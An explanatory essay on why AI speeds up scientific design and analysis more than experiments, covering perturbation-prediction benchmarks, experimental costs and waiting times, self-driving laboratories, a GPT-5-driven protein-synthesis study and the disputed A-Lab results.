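A widely used type of cell screen, Perturb-seq, starts with a dish of similar cells containing molecular machinery that can switch off a gene. Researchers add viruses carrying "guides", short pieces of genetic code that direct the machinery to particular genes. They use so few viruses that most cells receive at most one guide. A few days later, they separate the cells and attach a different barcode to the RNA in each, so they can tell which cell it came from. RNA consists of working copies of genes, so counting it shows how active each gene is. The guide in a cell identifies which gene was switched off.

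This is a controlled experiment because cells receive guides largely at random. But a model can learn far less from it than the number of cells suggests. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced a neural network called GEARS and used two screens of more than 170,000 cells each. One covered 1,543 perturbations (changes such as switching off a gene), and the other covered 1,092. On average, each perturbation was repeated in roughly 110 to 160 cells.

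| | Protein Data Bank | The two screens used for GEARS |
|---|---|---|
| One independent example | The shape of one protein | The effect of one perturbation in one type of cell |
| Number of examples | About 130,000 different proteins | 1,543 and 1,092 |
| Does the answer depend on conditions? | Often only slightly | Yes, including cell type, timing and growth conditions |
| Cheap additional data | Related sequences from other species | Measurements of undisturbed cells |

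Extra cells also can't remove batch effects, which are differences between groups of cells that researchers grew or processed separately. If a laboratory tests one drug on Monday and another on Tuesday, a change in temperature or chemicals may look like a difference between the drugs. Mixing treated and untreated cells in the same dish helps, but the effect of a treatment can still vary from batch to batch. The squared error of its estimated average effect is then typically

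σ_b²/m + σ_c²/n

where m is the number of batches, n the total number of cells, σ_b the variation in the effect between batches and σ_c the variation between cells. If σ_b is 0.1 and σ_c is 1, 100 cells from one batch give a typical error of 0.14. Using 10,000 cells from that batch only reduces it to 0.10, and 100 cells spread over ten batches do about as well.

### Deep models against simple formulas

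Developers have trained large "foundation models" on measurements of millions of single cells, hoping the models would learn how genes interact and predict the results of experiments nobody has done. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five of these models and two other deep-learning models, including GEARS, in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

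In the first test, the models had to predict the effect of increasing the activity of two genes at once. The data covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, and the researchers compared them on the other half with a formula that just adds up the separate effects:

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀

y_A and y_B are the measured results for each gene alone and y₀ is the result for untreated cells, all on a logarithmic scale. If one gene raises a measurement by 1 and the other by 0.5, the formula predicts a rise of 1.5. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this formula, which used no data on pairs.

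Adding the effects works well because genes rarely interact strongly enough to detect. Only 5,035 of 124,000 cases, or about 4%, clearly departed from the sum. A biologist would most want a model to predict these cases, but none of the deep models was better at finding them than a formula that always predicts no change.

The second test concerned single genes that the models had never seen perturbed. The competitors were the average result across all perturbations in the training data and a linear model:

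Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

Y is the table of results, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbed gene. G and P describe the measured and perturbed genes with ten numbers each, W is a ten-by-ten table of fitted weights, and b contains each row's average. None of the deep models consistently beat either baseline.

The best predictions came from the linear model when the researchers calculated P from another screen. For two of the three datasets in this test, that screen used a different type of cell. Using what the foundation models had learned from undisturbed cells helped much less. This is unsurprising because measurements of undisturbed cells are observations rather than interventions.

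Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code. The team acknowledges that it used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and did not remove perturbations that may have failed. But Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, also found that a simple method beat the best deep models, and *Systema* reports that simple averages did about as well as established models on ten datasets.

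### Replies and newer results

Part of the dispute is over how to score predictions. Most genes stay near their usual level of activity after a perturbation, so a model can look accurate without predicting any change. Suppose the usual levels are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a perturbation moves every gene up or down by 0.5 at random. A prediction of no change would still correlate with the result at about 0.985. *AI Scientists for Building Virtual-Cell Models* (2025) therefore also scores predictions on only the genes that changed.

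Even when a model is scored on predicting changes, it can score well by predicting the same response every time. This can happen if the virus stresses every cell it enters, because all the treated cells then differ from untreated ones in the same way. *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?* (2026) describes a recurring problem called "mode collapse", in which a model gives nearly the same answer for different perturbations. *VCBench* (2026) includes a test for this, which checks whether a prediction can be matched to the right experiment among several candidates.

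The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models do better on some newer measures and concludes that "the jury is still out". *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) presents PerturbedVAE, a deep model that beat several simple methods. On pairs of genes, PerturbedVAE scored close to the adding formula on one measure (0.449 against 0.442). It was much better at accounting for variation between individual cells, where the formula did worse than predicting the average.

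Other recent results still favour simple methods. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports such a result for a different task, in which a model sees how some groups of cells respond to a treatment and predicts how another group will. In November 2026, *The Delta Gap* found that a simple linear method beat all the deep models it tested on unseen perturbations. GEARS's predicted changes had a correlation of only 0.076 with the measured changes.

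*The Delta Gap* also suggests that existing screens contain information that models don't use. When the researchers used GEARS only to find similar experiments in the training data, and averaged their real results, the correlation rose to 0.211. When they chose the similar experiments by looking at the true answer, it reached 0.592. This can't be done for a new experiment, but it means that the data often already contained results resembling the right answer. Better ways of recognising which genes act alike could improve predictions without new screens, although even a perfect choice of experiments would leave much of the response unexplained.

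### Testing designed proteins

Protein designers start with a task, such as sticking to a particular virus, and look for an amino acid sequence that will do it. A wholly new protein has no natural relatives, so there is no evolutionary record of which variants work. Designers can use structure predictors to discard unpromising candidates, but they still need to make and test the rest.

Even a low success rate can be useful when laboratories are able to test many designs at once. If each design had an independent 10% chance of binding to its target, a laboratory that tested 29 designs would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. In practice, some targets are harder than others, and designs for the same target may share a flaw, so a laboratory could need to test many more.

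Binding also varies in strength. The share of target molecules with a protein attached is

θ = c / (c + K)

where c is the concentration of unattached protein and K is the concentration at which half the targets are occupied. At 1,000 nanomoles per litre, a protein with a K of 10 occupies 99% of its targets and one with a K of 1,000 occupies 50%, so a simple test might count both as successes. At 10 nanomoles per litre, the first still occupies half of its targets and the second only 1%. Even a strong binder may stick to the wrong molecules or break down in the body, and finding that out takes further experiments.

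## What experiments cost and how long they take

To test a designed protein, a laboratory first has to make it. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs a gene of 3,000 DNA bases. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* gives a 2024 price of about $0.10 a base, so that gene costs about $300. The staff then put the gene into living cells, wait for the cells to grow and produce the protein, purify the protein and test it. If a step fails, they have to pay for it again.

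### What goes into the cost

The cost of an experiment consists of equipment, materials, labour, failed runs and checking. A usable result costs roughly

c = (F/n + M + L) / p + V

F is the price of the equipment, and n is the number of runs it lasts. M and L are the costs of materials and labour for one run, and p is the share of runs that work. V is the cost of checking a result, for example by paying another laboratory to repeat the experiment.

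Suppose each run of the protein test costs $600, made up of $300 for the gene, $250 for labour and $50 for equipment. If half the runs fail and checking each successful result costs $200, a usable result costs $1,400. A free gene would reduce that to $800. Raising the success rate from 50% to 90% would instead reduce it to about $870, so in this example preventing failures saves nearly as much as getting the gene free.

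A robot could replace much of the labour, but only a busy laboratory would save money. A $500,000 robot adds $50 to the cost of each run if it does 10,000 runs, but $1,000 if the laboratory needs only 500.

Better reasoning can prevent some failures, but others have causes that nobody thought to record. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose London laboratory spent six months investigating a failing project. The cause was a chemical that leached out of a rubber gasket and interfered with a reaction. To find it, Rodriques argued, a robot would have had to notice an oily film that wasn't supposed to be there. Failures are probably also one reason a measured protein structure costs about $100,000.

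### Why reading DNA became cheap and writing it did not

Some of these costs can fall sharply. According to McCarty, the price of sequencing a human genome (reading all of its DNA) fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. By early 2025 the American manufacturer Ultima Genomics was advertising genome sequencing for $80, although that price covers only the chemicals and other supplies.

Writing DNA has become cheaper much more slowly. One base cost about $20 in 2000 and about 10 cents in 2024, and McCarty reports that the price had stopped falling by 2020. The supplier Twist Bioscience was already selling genes for 7 to 9 cents a base in 2018, which suggests that the decline stopped earlier.

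Part of the explanation is how each process deals with errors. From the mid-2000s, new sequencing machines could read millions of DNA fragments at once. Each reading contains mistakes, but a laboratory can read every part of the genome about 30 times and correct most of them by using the most common reading at each position.

DNA manufacturers build each strand one base at a time, and a wrong or missing base stays in the molecule. If each step succeeds 99.5% of the time, 37% of strands with 200 bases come out complete, but only about three in ten million strands with 3,000 bases do. Manufacturers therefore make short strands, join them together and check the result. They can make thousands of short strands in parallel on a chip, but must assemble and check each customer's gene separately. Chemistry probably doesn't fully explain the price of a gene, since prices also depend on competition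 and demand.

### A 30-day experiment

Cheaper DNA does not make cells grow faster. Suppose a biologist edits a gene in a single human cell and needs a million copies of that cell to test the effect. Human cells divide about once a day, so growing the copies takes 20 days (2²⁰ is about a million). The other stages of the experiment take ten days.

| Stage | Days | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
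| Design | 2 | Better reasoning; software |
| Set-up | 3 | Money for ready-made parts; automation |
| Waiting for the cells to grow | 20 | None of these, unless the biologist changes the experiment |
| Measurement | 2 | Money for faster instruments; automation |
| Analysis | 3 | Better reasoning; software |

If software and robots made every step instant except the waiting, a cycle would still take 20 days, so research would go only 1.5 times as fast.

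This is an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to explain why adding processors speeds up a program less than people expect. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) gives the formula as

speed-up = 1 / (1 − τ + τ/s)

where τ is the share of the original time that can be shortened and s is how many times faster that part becomes. In the example τ is 1/3. Doing the other work ten times as fast shortens the cycle to 21 days, a speed-up of 1.43. Making it instant saves only one more day.

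*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people who work with AI agents, where the part that doesn't speed up is the human thinking that new problems require. It also mentions the computer scientist John Gustafson's 1988 counterargument that people with faster machines can take on more work in the same time. The biologist could likewise use the ten saved days to prepare more cultures and get more results, though each result would still take 20 days.

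### Shortening the wait

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of a process always takes the same amount of time. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) describes maximum cell growth rates and the speed of protein folding as limits that automation cannot remove, and notes that automated laboratories plan around them. But a biologist who can't make cells divide faster may be able to use a method that needs fewer divisions.

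For example, an instrument that needs only a thousand cells would shorten the growth stage from 20 days to 10. The whole cycle would then take 20 days if the other stages were unchanged. If those stages were instant, it would take 10 days, three times as fast as the original. Starting with a thousand cells instead of one would also save ten days, but the cells might not all carry the same edit.

Changing the organism can save even more time. The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, so 20 doublings take less than seven hours. Another bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, divides every 9.4 minutes and would take just over three hours. But neither bacterium helps a biologist who needs to know how a human cell behaves.

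Biologists use *E. coli* to copy DNA for other experiments. This process, called cloning, takes up to a week. Someone has to copy the DNA, paste it into a loop of DNA and insert the loop into cells, and each step takes between several hours and a day. McCarty estimates that faster-growing bacteria, or a method that needs no organisms, could save a day or two. Since the United States has more than 500,000 life scientists, even a 10% improvement in a common method could save millions of hours.

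### Tests in parallel and in series

Spending more money often makes it possible to run more tests at once, but it helps less when each test depends on the result of the previous one.

Suppose an engineer wants to improve an enzyme by changing five of its amino acids, with 20 possibilities at each position, and each round of tests takes 30 days. The engineer can try all 20 at the first position, keep the best, and move on to the next. This takes 100 tests and 150 days. Testing every combination at once would take only 30 days but require 20⁵, or 3.2 million, tests.

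The slower method also assumes that the best choice at one position does not depend on the choices at the others. If it does, the engineer may miss the best combination or need more rounds. A model that correctly predicted the best choice at three of the positions would leave two rounds, or 60 days. Better reasoning can speed up research by more than Amdahl's law suggests for a single cycle, because it can reduce the number of cycles.

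Careful design can sometimes save money without adding rounds. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 chemicals makes cells glow. A biologist could number the chemicals in binary, as in the search for causal links, and test one mixture for each of the ten digits. The ten tests can run in parallel, and the pattern of glowing mixtures gives the number of the right chemical. This fails if two chemicals make cells glow or if one blocks another.

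In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (Coley, 2026), the chemical engineer Connor Coley argues that laboratories should judge automation by how much it speeds up learning rather than by how many experiments it runs per day. He points out that many molecules take months or years to make. A laboratory that spends a year making one molecule gains little from a machine that can test a thousand a day.

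### How long different fields have to wait

The table shows how widely waiting times vary, and the rest of this part explains the longer ones.

| Process | Typical time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| One division of *E. coli* | 20 minutes | Copying the cell's contents |
| One division of a human cell | About a day | The same |
| Cloning a piece of DNA | Up to a week | Several steps, including bacterial growth |
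| Standard humidity test for solar panels | 1,000 hours (six weeks) | Chemical damage, sped up by heat |
| Pressure tests for plastic pipes | 9,000 hours or more (over a year) | Slow stretching and cracking |
| Phase 3 clinical trial | About four years | Recruiting patients and following their health |
| Building CERN's proposed next collider | About 15 years | Digging, construction and funding |

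Materials have to last much longer than anybody wants to wait for a test result. Japan's National Institute for Materials Science kept a piece of steel under load in a furnace for more than 40 years to measure how slowly it stretched. Engineers usually heat the material to speed up the damage instead. If the damage comes from a chemical reaction with an energy barrier E, raising the absolute temperature from T₁ to T₂ speeds it up by a factor of

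exp[(E / k_B) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. For a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, going from 25 °C to 85 °C makes the reaction about 96 times as fast, so 95 days in an oven correspond to 25 years outdoors.

This shortens the wait itself, so it avoids the limit in Amdahl's law, but the result depends on the assumed barrier. If the barrier is really 0.5 electronvolts, the same 95 days correspond to less than seven years. Heat may also start reactions that would never happen outdoors. Engineers can check for both problems by testing at several temperatures and comparing the results with material that has aged naturally.

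Clinical trials take years even when they go well. The durations below are medians from a 2019 analysis by Chi Heem Wong, Kien Wei Siah and Andrew Lo. The costs are averages, in 2013 dollars, that Joseph DiMasi and two colleagues calculated from data on 106 drugs. Adjusting for general inflation since then would add about 40%.

| Phase | Main purpose | Usual number of people | Duration | Cost per drug entering the phase |
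|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a safe dose | 20–100 | 1.6 years | $25 million |
| 2 | Look for a benefit and side effects | Up to several hundred | 2.9 years | $59 million |
| 3 | Compare with a placebo or existing treatment | 300–3,000 | 3.8 years | $255 million |

Estimates of these costs differ widely. In 2018, Thomas Moore and colleagues put the median cost of a single trial that led to a drug's approval at $19 million. DiMasi's figures differ partly because they include all the trials of a drug in the same phase, and a company often runs several.

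The three phases add up to more than eight years. If finding a drug and testing it in the laboratory takes four years, making that work instant would speed up the whole process about 1.5 times, as in the cell example.

Enrolling more patients can shorten some trials. Suppose researchers need to observe 300 deaths to compare two treatments, and 10% of the patients die each year. They have to wait about 3.4 years with 1,000 patients, but only one year with 3,000. Recruiting so many people also takes time, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that software that searches health records for suitable patients could help.

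Pfizer and BioNTech tested their Covid-19 vaccine this way in 2020. They enrolled more than 43,000 people and counted 170 infections within four months, partly because the virus was spreading so fast. To save time, the companies also began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccine worked.

A trial that tests whether a treatment keeps people in remission for five years takes at least five years, however many patients enroll. The science writer Ruxandra Teslo, cited in the online AI publication Transformer, notes that a drug with a better chance of working takes just as long to prove effective. Researchers can shorten the wait by measuring something that changes sooner, such as the amount of a protein in the blood. But they first have to show that the early change reliably predicts survival, which requires data from long trials.

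In particle physics, the long wait is mostly for equipment. CERN, the laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider, has proposed a new collider in a 91 km tunnel. Its 2025 feasibility study put the cost of the first stage at about 15 billion Swiss francs, more than ten times CERN's annual budget. Construction would start in the early 2030s and experiments in the second half of the 2040s. More money each year might bring that forward somewhat. Better reasoning could improve the design or extract more from existing data, but physicists would still need a new machine to produce collisions at higher energies or in greater numbers than any machine has reached.

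### More ideas than tests

If AI speeds up design and analysis but not experiments, untested ideas should pile up. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 active scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

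In a survey reported in DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), scientists most often named physical experiments and data collection as the biggest constraint on research. This was the answer of 24% of all the scientists and 30% of those in the physical sciences and engineering. In many fields, the scientists spent nearly eight hours a week on this work.

These figures come from people's own impressions. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which Hall notes may have included too many frequent AI users. With 637 answers, the 41% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, not counting any bias from the panels. The survey also can't show how much of the backlog AI caused, since a laboratory may fall behind after losing staff or funding.

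Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of the scientists surveyed said AI saved them time. Those with net savings gained just under seven hours a week on average. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. Saving time at a desk doesn't necessarily finish a project sooner, because cells still need 20 days in an incubator.

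Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's research messages.

Cost and delay are less of a problem in fields that can test ideas on a computer. A mathematician can have software check a proof, and a computer scientist can run a new algorithm at once. But Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, points out that in physical fields, checking a model's prediction means doing the experiment. About half of the surveyed scientists said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, perhaps because those are easier to check.

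Whether a growing backlog matters depends on how good the ideas are, which the survey did not measure. DeepTech gives the example of a group that used to have ten ideas a month and could test eight. With AI, it has a hundred ideas but can test only ten. Suppose one idea in ten is right, with or without AI. The group used to confirm an average of 0.8 good ideas a month. It would now confirm one on average if it picked its ten tests at random, or ten if it could rank the ideas perfectly.

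The benefit of generating ideas easily therefore depends mostly on how well the group chooses which to test. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends weighing how plausible an idea is, what the test costs and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. These criteria can conflict, because the group learns very little from a cheap test of an idea that is almost certainly right, but may rule out half of the remaining explanations with an expensive test of an idea that is as likely to be wrong as right.

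## Laboratories where software chooses the experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, software picks the next experiment and machines carry it out. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), a robot that works through a fixed list is ordinary automation. A laboratory becomes self-driving when the results of earlier experiments determine the later ones.

King's survey traces such laboratories to two machines. Adam, reported in 2009, studied what yeast genes do. It kept a list of rival hypotheses, chose experiments that would tell them apart and revised their probabilities after each result. Eve, reported in 2015, searched for drugs by testing compounds and using the results to choose which to test next. Like Eve, most current self-driving laboratories search for the best recipe rather than an explanation.

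### One round of the loop

In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), Qin, Wu and colleagues built a simple example with a commercial robot and grocery-store food colouring. The robot had to reproduce the colour of an unknown mixture of red, yellow and blue dye and water, and each of its mixtures had to total 250 microlitres. An instrument measured how much light each mixture absorbed at three wavelengths.

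The robot began with 12 random mixtures. The software fitted a statistical model to the results and used it to predict the absorbance of every mixture the robot could make and to estimate how uncertain each prediction was. It then scored each mixture and chose the one with the highest score. The robot pipetted that mixture and the instrument measured its absorbance. The software added the result to the data, fitted the model again and chose the next mixture. Each round took about five minutes, and the robot completed 48 rounds without help.

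This method is called Bayesian optimisation. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. Suppose a chemist expects a reaction to yield about 50%, give or take 12 points, at any temperature in some range. A test at 800 °C yields 60%. If the yield at another temperature has a correlation of r with the yield at 800 °C, the model predicts

μ = 50 + r × (60 − 50), with an uncertainty of σ = 12 × √(1 − r²)

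At 810 °C, r might be 0.9, which gives a prediction of 59 ± 5.2. At 900 °C, r might be 0.2, which gives 52 ± 11.8. Weather services use the same reasoning when they correct their estimate of a valley's temperature using a thermometer in the next town.

### Exploring and exploiting

Which temperature should the chemist try next? Staying close to a good result is called exploiting, and trying somewhere uncertain is called exploring. A common score, expected improvement, combines the two. It is the average amount by which a new result would beat the best so far, b, counting a worse result as zero:

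EI = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − b) / σ

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and φ(z) is the curve's height there. With b at 60, the score is 1.62 for 810 °C and 1.74 for 900 °C, so the software moves away from the mediocre first result and chooses 900 °C. If the first test had yielded 70% instead, the scores would have been 1.24 and 0.47, and the software would have stayed near 800 °C to refine a good result.

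Another common score is μ + κσ, where the laboratory chooses κ. A large κ favours exploration. After a first yield of 70%, the software would choose 810 °C if κ were below about 2.1 and 900 °C if it were higher.

### Expected information gain

A laboratory that wants to know which explanation is right needs a different score. Uncertainty about a set of hypotheses θ can be measured by its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each hypothesis. The expected information gain of an experiment x is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result y:

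EIG(x) = H(θ) − Σ p(y | x) H(θ | x, y)

This equals the average, over all possible results, of the information in Finkelstein's formula for a single reading.

Suppose exactly one of eight genes makes an enzyme, and all eight are equally likely. The entropy is 3 bits. A test that shows whether the gene is among a chosen four yields 1 bit of information whether the answer is yes or no. A test of one gene yields 0.54 bits on average, because the answer will probably be no. If the test of four gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, its expected yield drops to 0.53 bits. If the reliable test of four genes costs $300 and the test of one costs $100, the test of one yields more information per dollar.

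An optimiser searching for the best recipe soon stops testing those that look poor, so its data are skewed towards promising recipes and provide little evidence about why the others fail. Both scores also depend on the model used to calculate them. If the enzyme comes from a ninth gene that is not on its list, the software can correctly calculate each test's expected gain from that list and still assign a high probability to the wrong gene.

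### How many experiments this saves

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed studies that compared such software with a simpler way of choosing experiments. They used two measures. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments the simpler method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the software needs:

AF = n(reference) / n(software)

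The enhancement factor compares the best results after the same number of experiments:

EF = best result(software) / best result(reference)

The median acceleration factor was 6, and the values ranged from 1.3 to 100.

An acceleration factor of 6 means that the software needs one-sixth as many tests as random search to reach the same result. Each random test has a 99% chance of missing the top 1% of recipes, so n tests all miss with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half at n = 69. Random search therefore needs 69 tests for an even chance of finding a recipe in the top 1%, while the software needs about 12. Twelve random tests would have an even chance of reaching only the top 6%.

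How much the software reduces the number of experiments depends on the target. In one study of 3D-printed structures, it needed 18 times fewer experiments than a grid search to match the grid's best result. The reduction was 56-fold when the target was the best result the software itself had found.

The factor also depends on what the software is compared with. Most of the 33 factors that Adesiji and colleagues list are relative to random search, which few chemists would use. Only two are relative to people, and both are 1.3. One of these comes from a study that varied only temperature, in which experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten. People may do worse when there are more variables. In another study in the review, 50 expert chemists competed with an optimiser to improve a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments,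 but the optimiser was ahead on average by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists found them.

The median of 6 is a rough guide. Most of the comparisons replayed old data instead of running new experiments. The seven factors from new physical experiments have a higher median, 18, although two of them come from the same study. Also, only about 40% of the papers on self-driving laboratories made any such comparison, and researchers may be less likely to publish one that makes their laboratory look bad.

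Enhancement factors varied from about 1.1 to 23, mainly because materials differ in how much they can be improved. If the best possible alloy is only 1.3 times as strong as the median one, no method can find an alloy much more than 1.3 times as strong as a random choice. The advantage over random search was usually greatest after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, then began to shrink.

### Why "100 times faster" means something else

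The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic powders, works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026). That figure describes throughput, or how quickly a laboratory completes experiments. The acceleration factor describes how many experiments it needs, whoever does them, so a laboratory could do well on either measure without doing well on the other.

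These two advantages can conflict. Suppose each test takes a day in a furnace. Software that needs 12 tests, and chooses each one using the previous result, takes 12 days. A laboratory with 69 furnaces could run 69 random tests at once and have the same chance of success after one day. In practice, laboratories often compromise by choosing tests in batches, which gives the software fewer chances to learn from results. Neither advantage shortens the day that each test spends in the furnace.

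### GPT-5 and 36,000 mixtures

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes one of the largest experiments of this kind, which used big batches. Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston and gave it the task of finding a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells.

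In this process, technicians break open bacteria and keep the lysate, a liquid that contains the cells' protein-making machinery. They add DNA for the protein they want, along with salts, sugars and other chemicals. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the yield from the brightness.

GPT-5 designed experiments for plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held 78 mixtures in four copies each, plus controls. Software rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. The robots then mixed and incubated the reactions, and GPT-5 analysed the yields, wrote notes and designed the next batch. It had designed the first batch without any data. In six months, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, 29,527 of them in the six main rounds.

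The cheapest mixture made protein for $422 a gram. The best published method, which another group had reported in 2025, cost $698, so the saving was 40%. The cost per gram is the cost per litre divided by the yield:

$1,676 per litre / 2.4 grams per litre = $698 per gram

$1,283 per litre / 3.04 grams per litre = $422 per gram

The mixture therefore cost 23% less per litre and yielded 27% more protein.

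It is hard to tell how much of this was due to GPT-5. The published figures imply that about five-sixths of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA. Ginkgo's standard protocol fixed the amounts of both, so GPT-5 apparently did not choose them. It may still deserve credit for keeping the yield high with less of both. But halfway through, the staff improved the lysate and changed the DNA. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the $698 method. Performance then jumped, and no test separated the effects of these changes.

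Smith and colleagues also took the $698 figure from the earlier paper instead of making that mixture themselves, so differences between the two laboratories could account for part of the gain. They did not run random search or Bayesian optimisation in parallel to choose mixtures, so the study gives no acceleration factor. Other researchers had already automated the same task with a statistical method. *An AI-driven workflow for the accelerated optimization of cell-free protein synthesis* (Khalil, Elsawah and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that picks informative and varied mixtures.

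The best evidence for GPT-5's chemical reasoning is its work before it saw the earlier paper. It identified one group of ingredients as the main cost among the chemicals and suggested cheaper substitutes, several of which were central to the published method.

Its later conclusions are weaker. In the final round, mixtures with the chemical spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. But GPT-5 chose which mixtures got spermidine and may have added it to recipes that were already promising. Recipe quality would then be a confounder, even though every mixture was a real experiment. Smith and colleagues say that such explanations need further tests.

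Only two of the 480 plates in the main rounds had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, and every well it had designed contained only glucose and ribose. But the recipes may not transfer to other products. When the researchers used one of the best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, a standard laboratory test showed clear amounts of only six. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges this limit and adds that people still had to improve the protocols and handle the chemicals.

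### The A-Lab and its correction

GPT-5 could evaluate its mixtures by how brightly they glowed. Measurement was harder for the A-Lab, which had to identify the compound it had made.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. The targets came from catalogues of predicted materials. For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed ingredients, and another proposed a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground the product and measured it with X-rays. If less than half the sample was the target, another program suggested a better route based on the reactions seen so far.

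As with protein crystals, software adjusts a proposed structure until its calculated X-ray pattern, here a series of peaks, matches the measured one. A good match is only weak evidence for the proposed structure if a known compound would match equally well.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon criticised the results online. He and other chemists examined the compounds one by one in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They found problems with 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab had classed as full successes, and some had more than one.

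| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated X-ray pattern was a very poor match | 18 |
| The structure used for the match was not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were in the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The most common problem involved disorder, which also affected MatterGen's compound. The catalogues list only ordered crystals, but in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random. For example, the A-Lab's target Mg₃NiO₄ had magnesium and nickel in a regular arrangement, which should have produced an extra X-ray peak near 21 degrees, but the peak was missing. The crystal's repeating unit was also 4.203 ångströms wide, as expected for a random mixture of three parts magnesium oxide to one part nickel oxide, a kind of mixture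 chemists have studied for years.

For some compounds, X-rays could hardly have settled the question. Tin and antimony, for example, have 50 and 51 electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally, so the pattern barely changes if they swap places. Leeman and colleagues concluded that none of the A-Lab's materials were new when the paper came out.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the compounds. Chemistry World (2024) quotes him as having "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement" of the X-ray data. He wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do by itself.

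The journal later published an *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said "new" had meant new to the prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". They had rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes; the other four were inconclusive. The researchers also removed one more compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. The original paper's title now refers to "inorganic" instead of "novel" materials.

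The A-Lab team conceded the main point about novelty in its correction, but it and Leeman and colleagues still disagree about what the lab made. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. Leeman and colleagues would call many of those products known compounds. By the paper's standard, the A-Lab made 36 of 57 targets, which is still useful if the aim is to automate making powders.

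In the corrected figures, recipes based on published work produced 30 of the 36 compounds. The closed loop, in which the software learned from failed attempts, produced the other six and improved the yield of three more. The laboratory tried 353 recipes in all, and about 30% of them worked.

### What still needs people

Many interruptions are mundane. According to Scientific American, a rack may jam, a sample may spill or an ingredient may run out at night in the A-Lab. The robots can't always recover, so a graduate student gets a message, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed. Some instruments were never designed for robots, and early on the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

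In the first GPT-5 round, identical mixtures on the same plate often differed in yield by more than 40% because some of the chemicals were forming solids or were too concentrated to dispense accurately. Ginkgo's staff tested the solutions by hand and changed them, which reduced the typical variation to 17%.

Materials also behave in ways the software can't respond to. Of the A-Lab's 17 failed targets, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. One target failed because an ingredient evaporated, and another because the sample melted and formed a glass. A chemist would usually try regrinding a slow-reacting powder and heating it again, but the A-Lab's software did not have that option. When the researchers did this by hand, they obtained two more targets by their own count, including the disputed Mg₃NiO₄.

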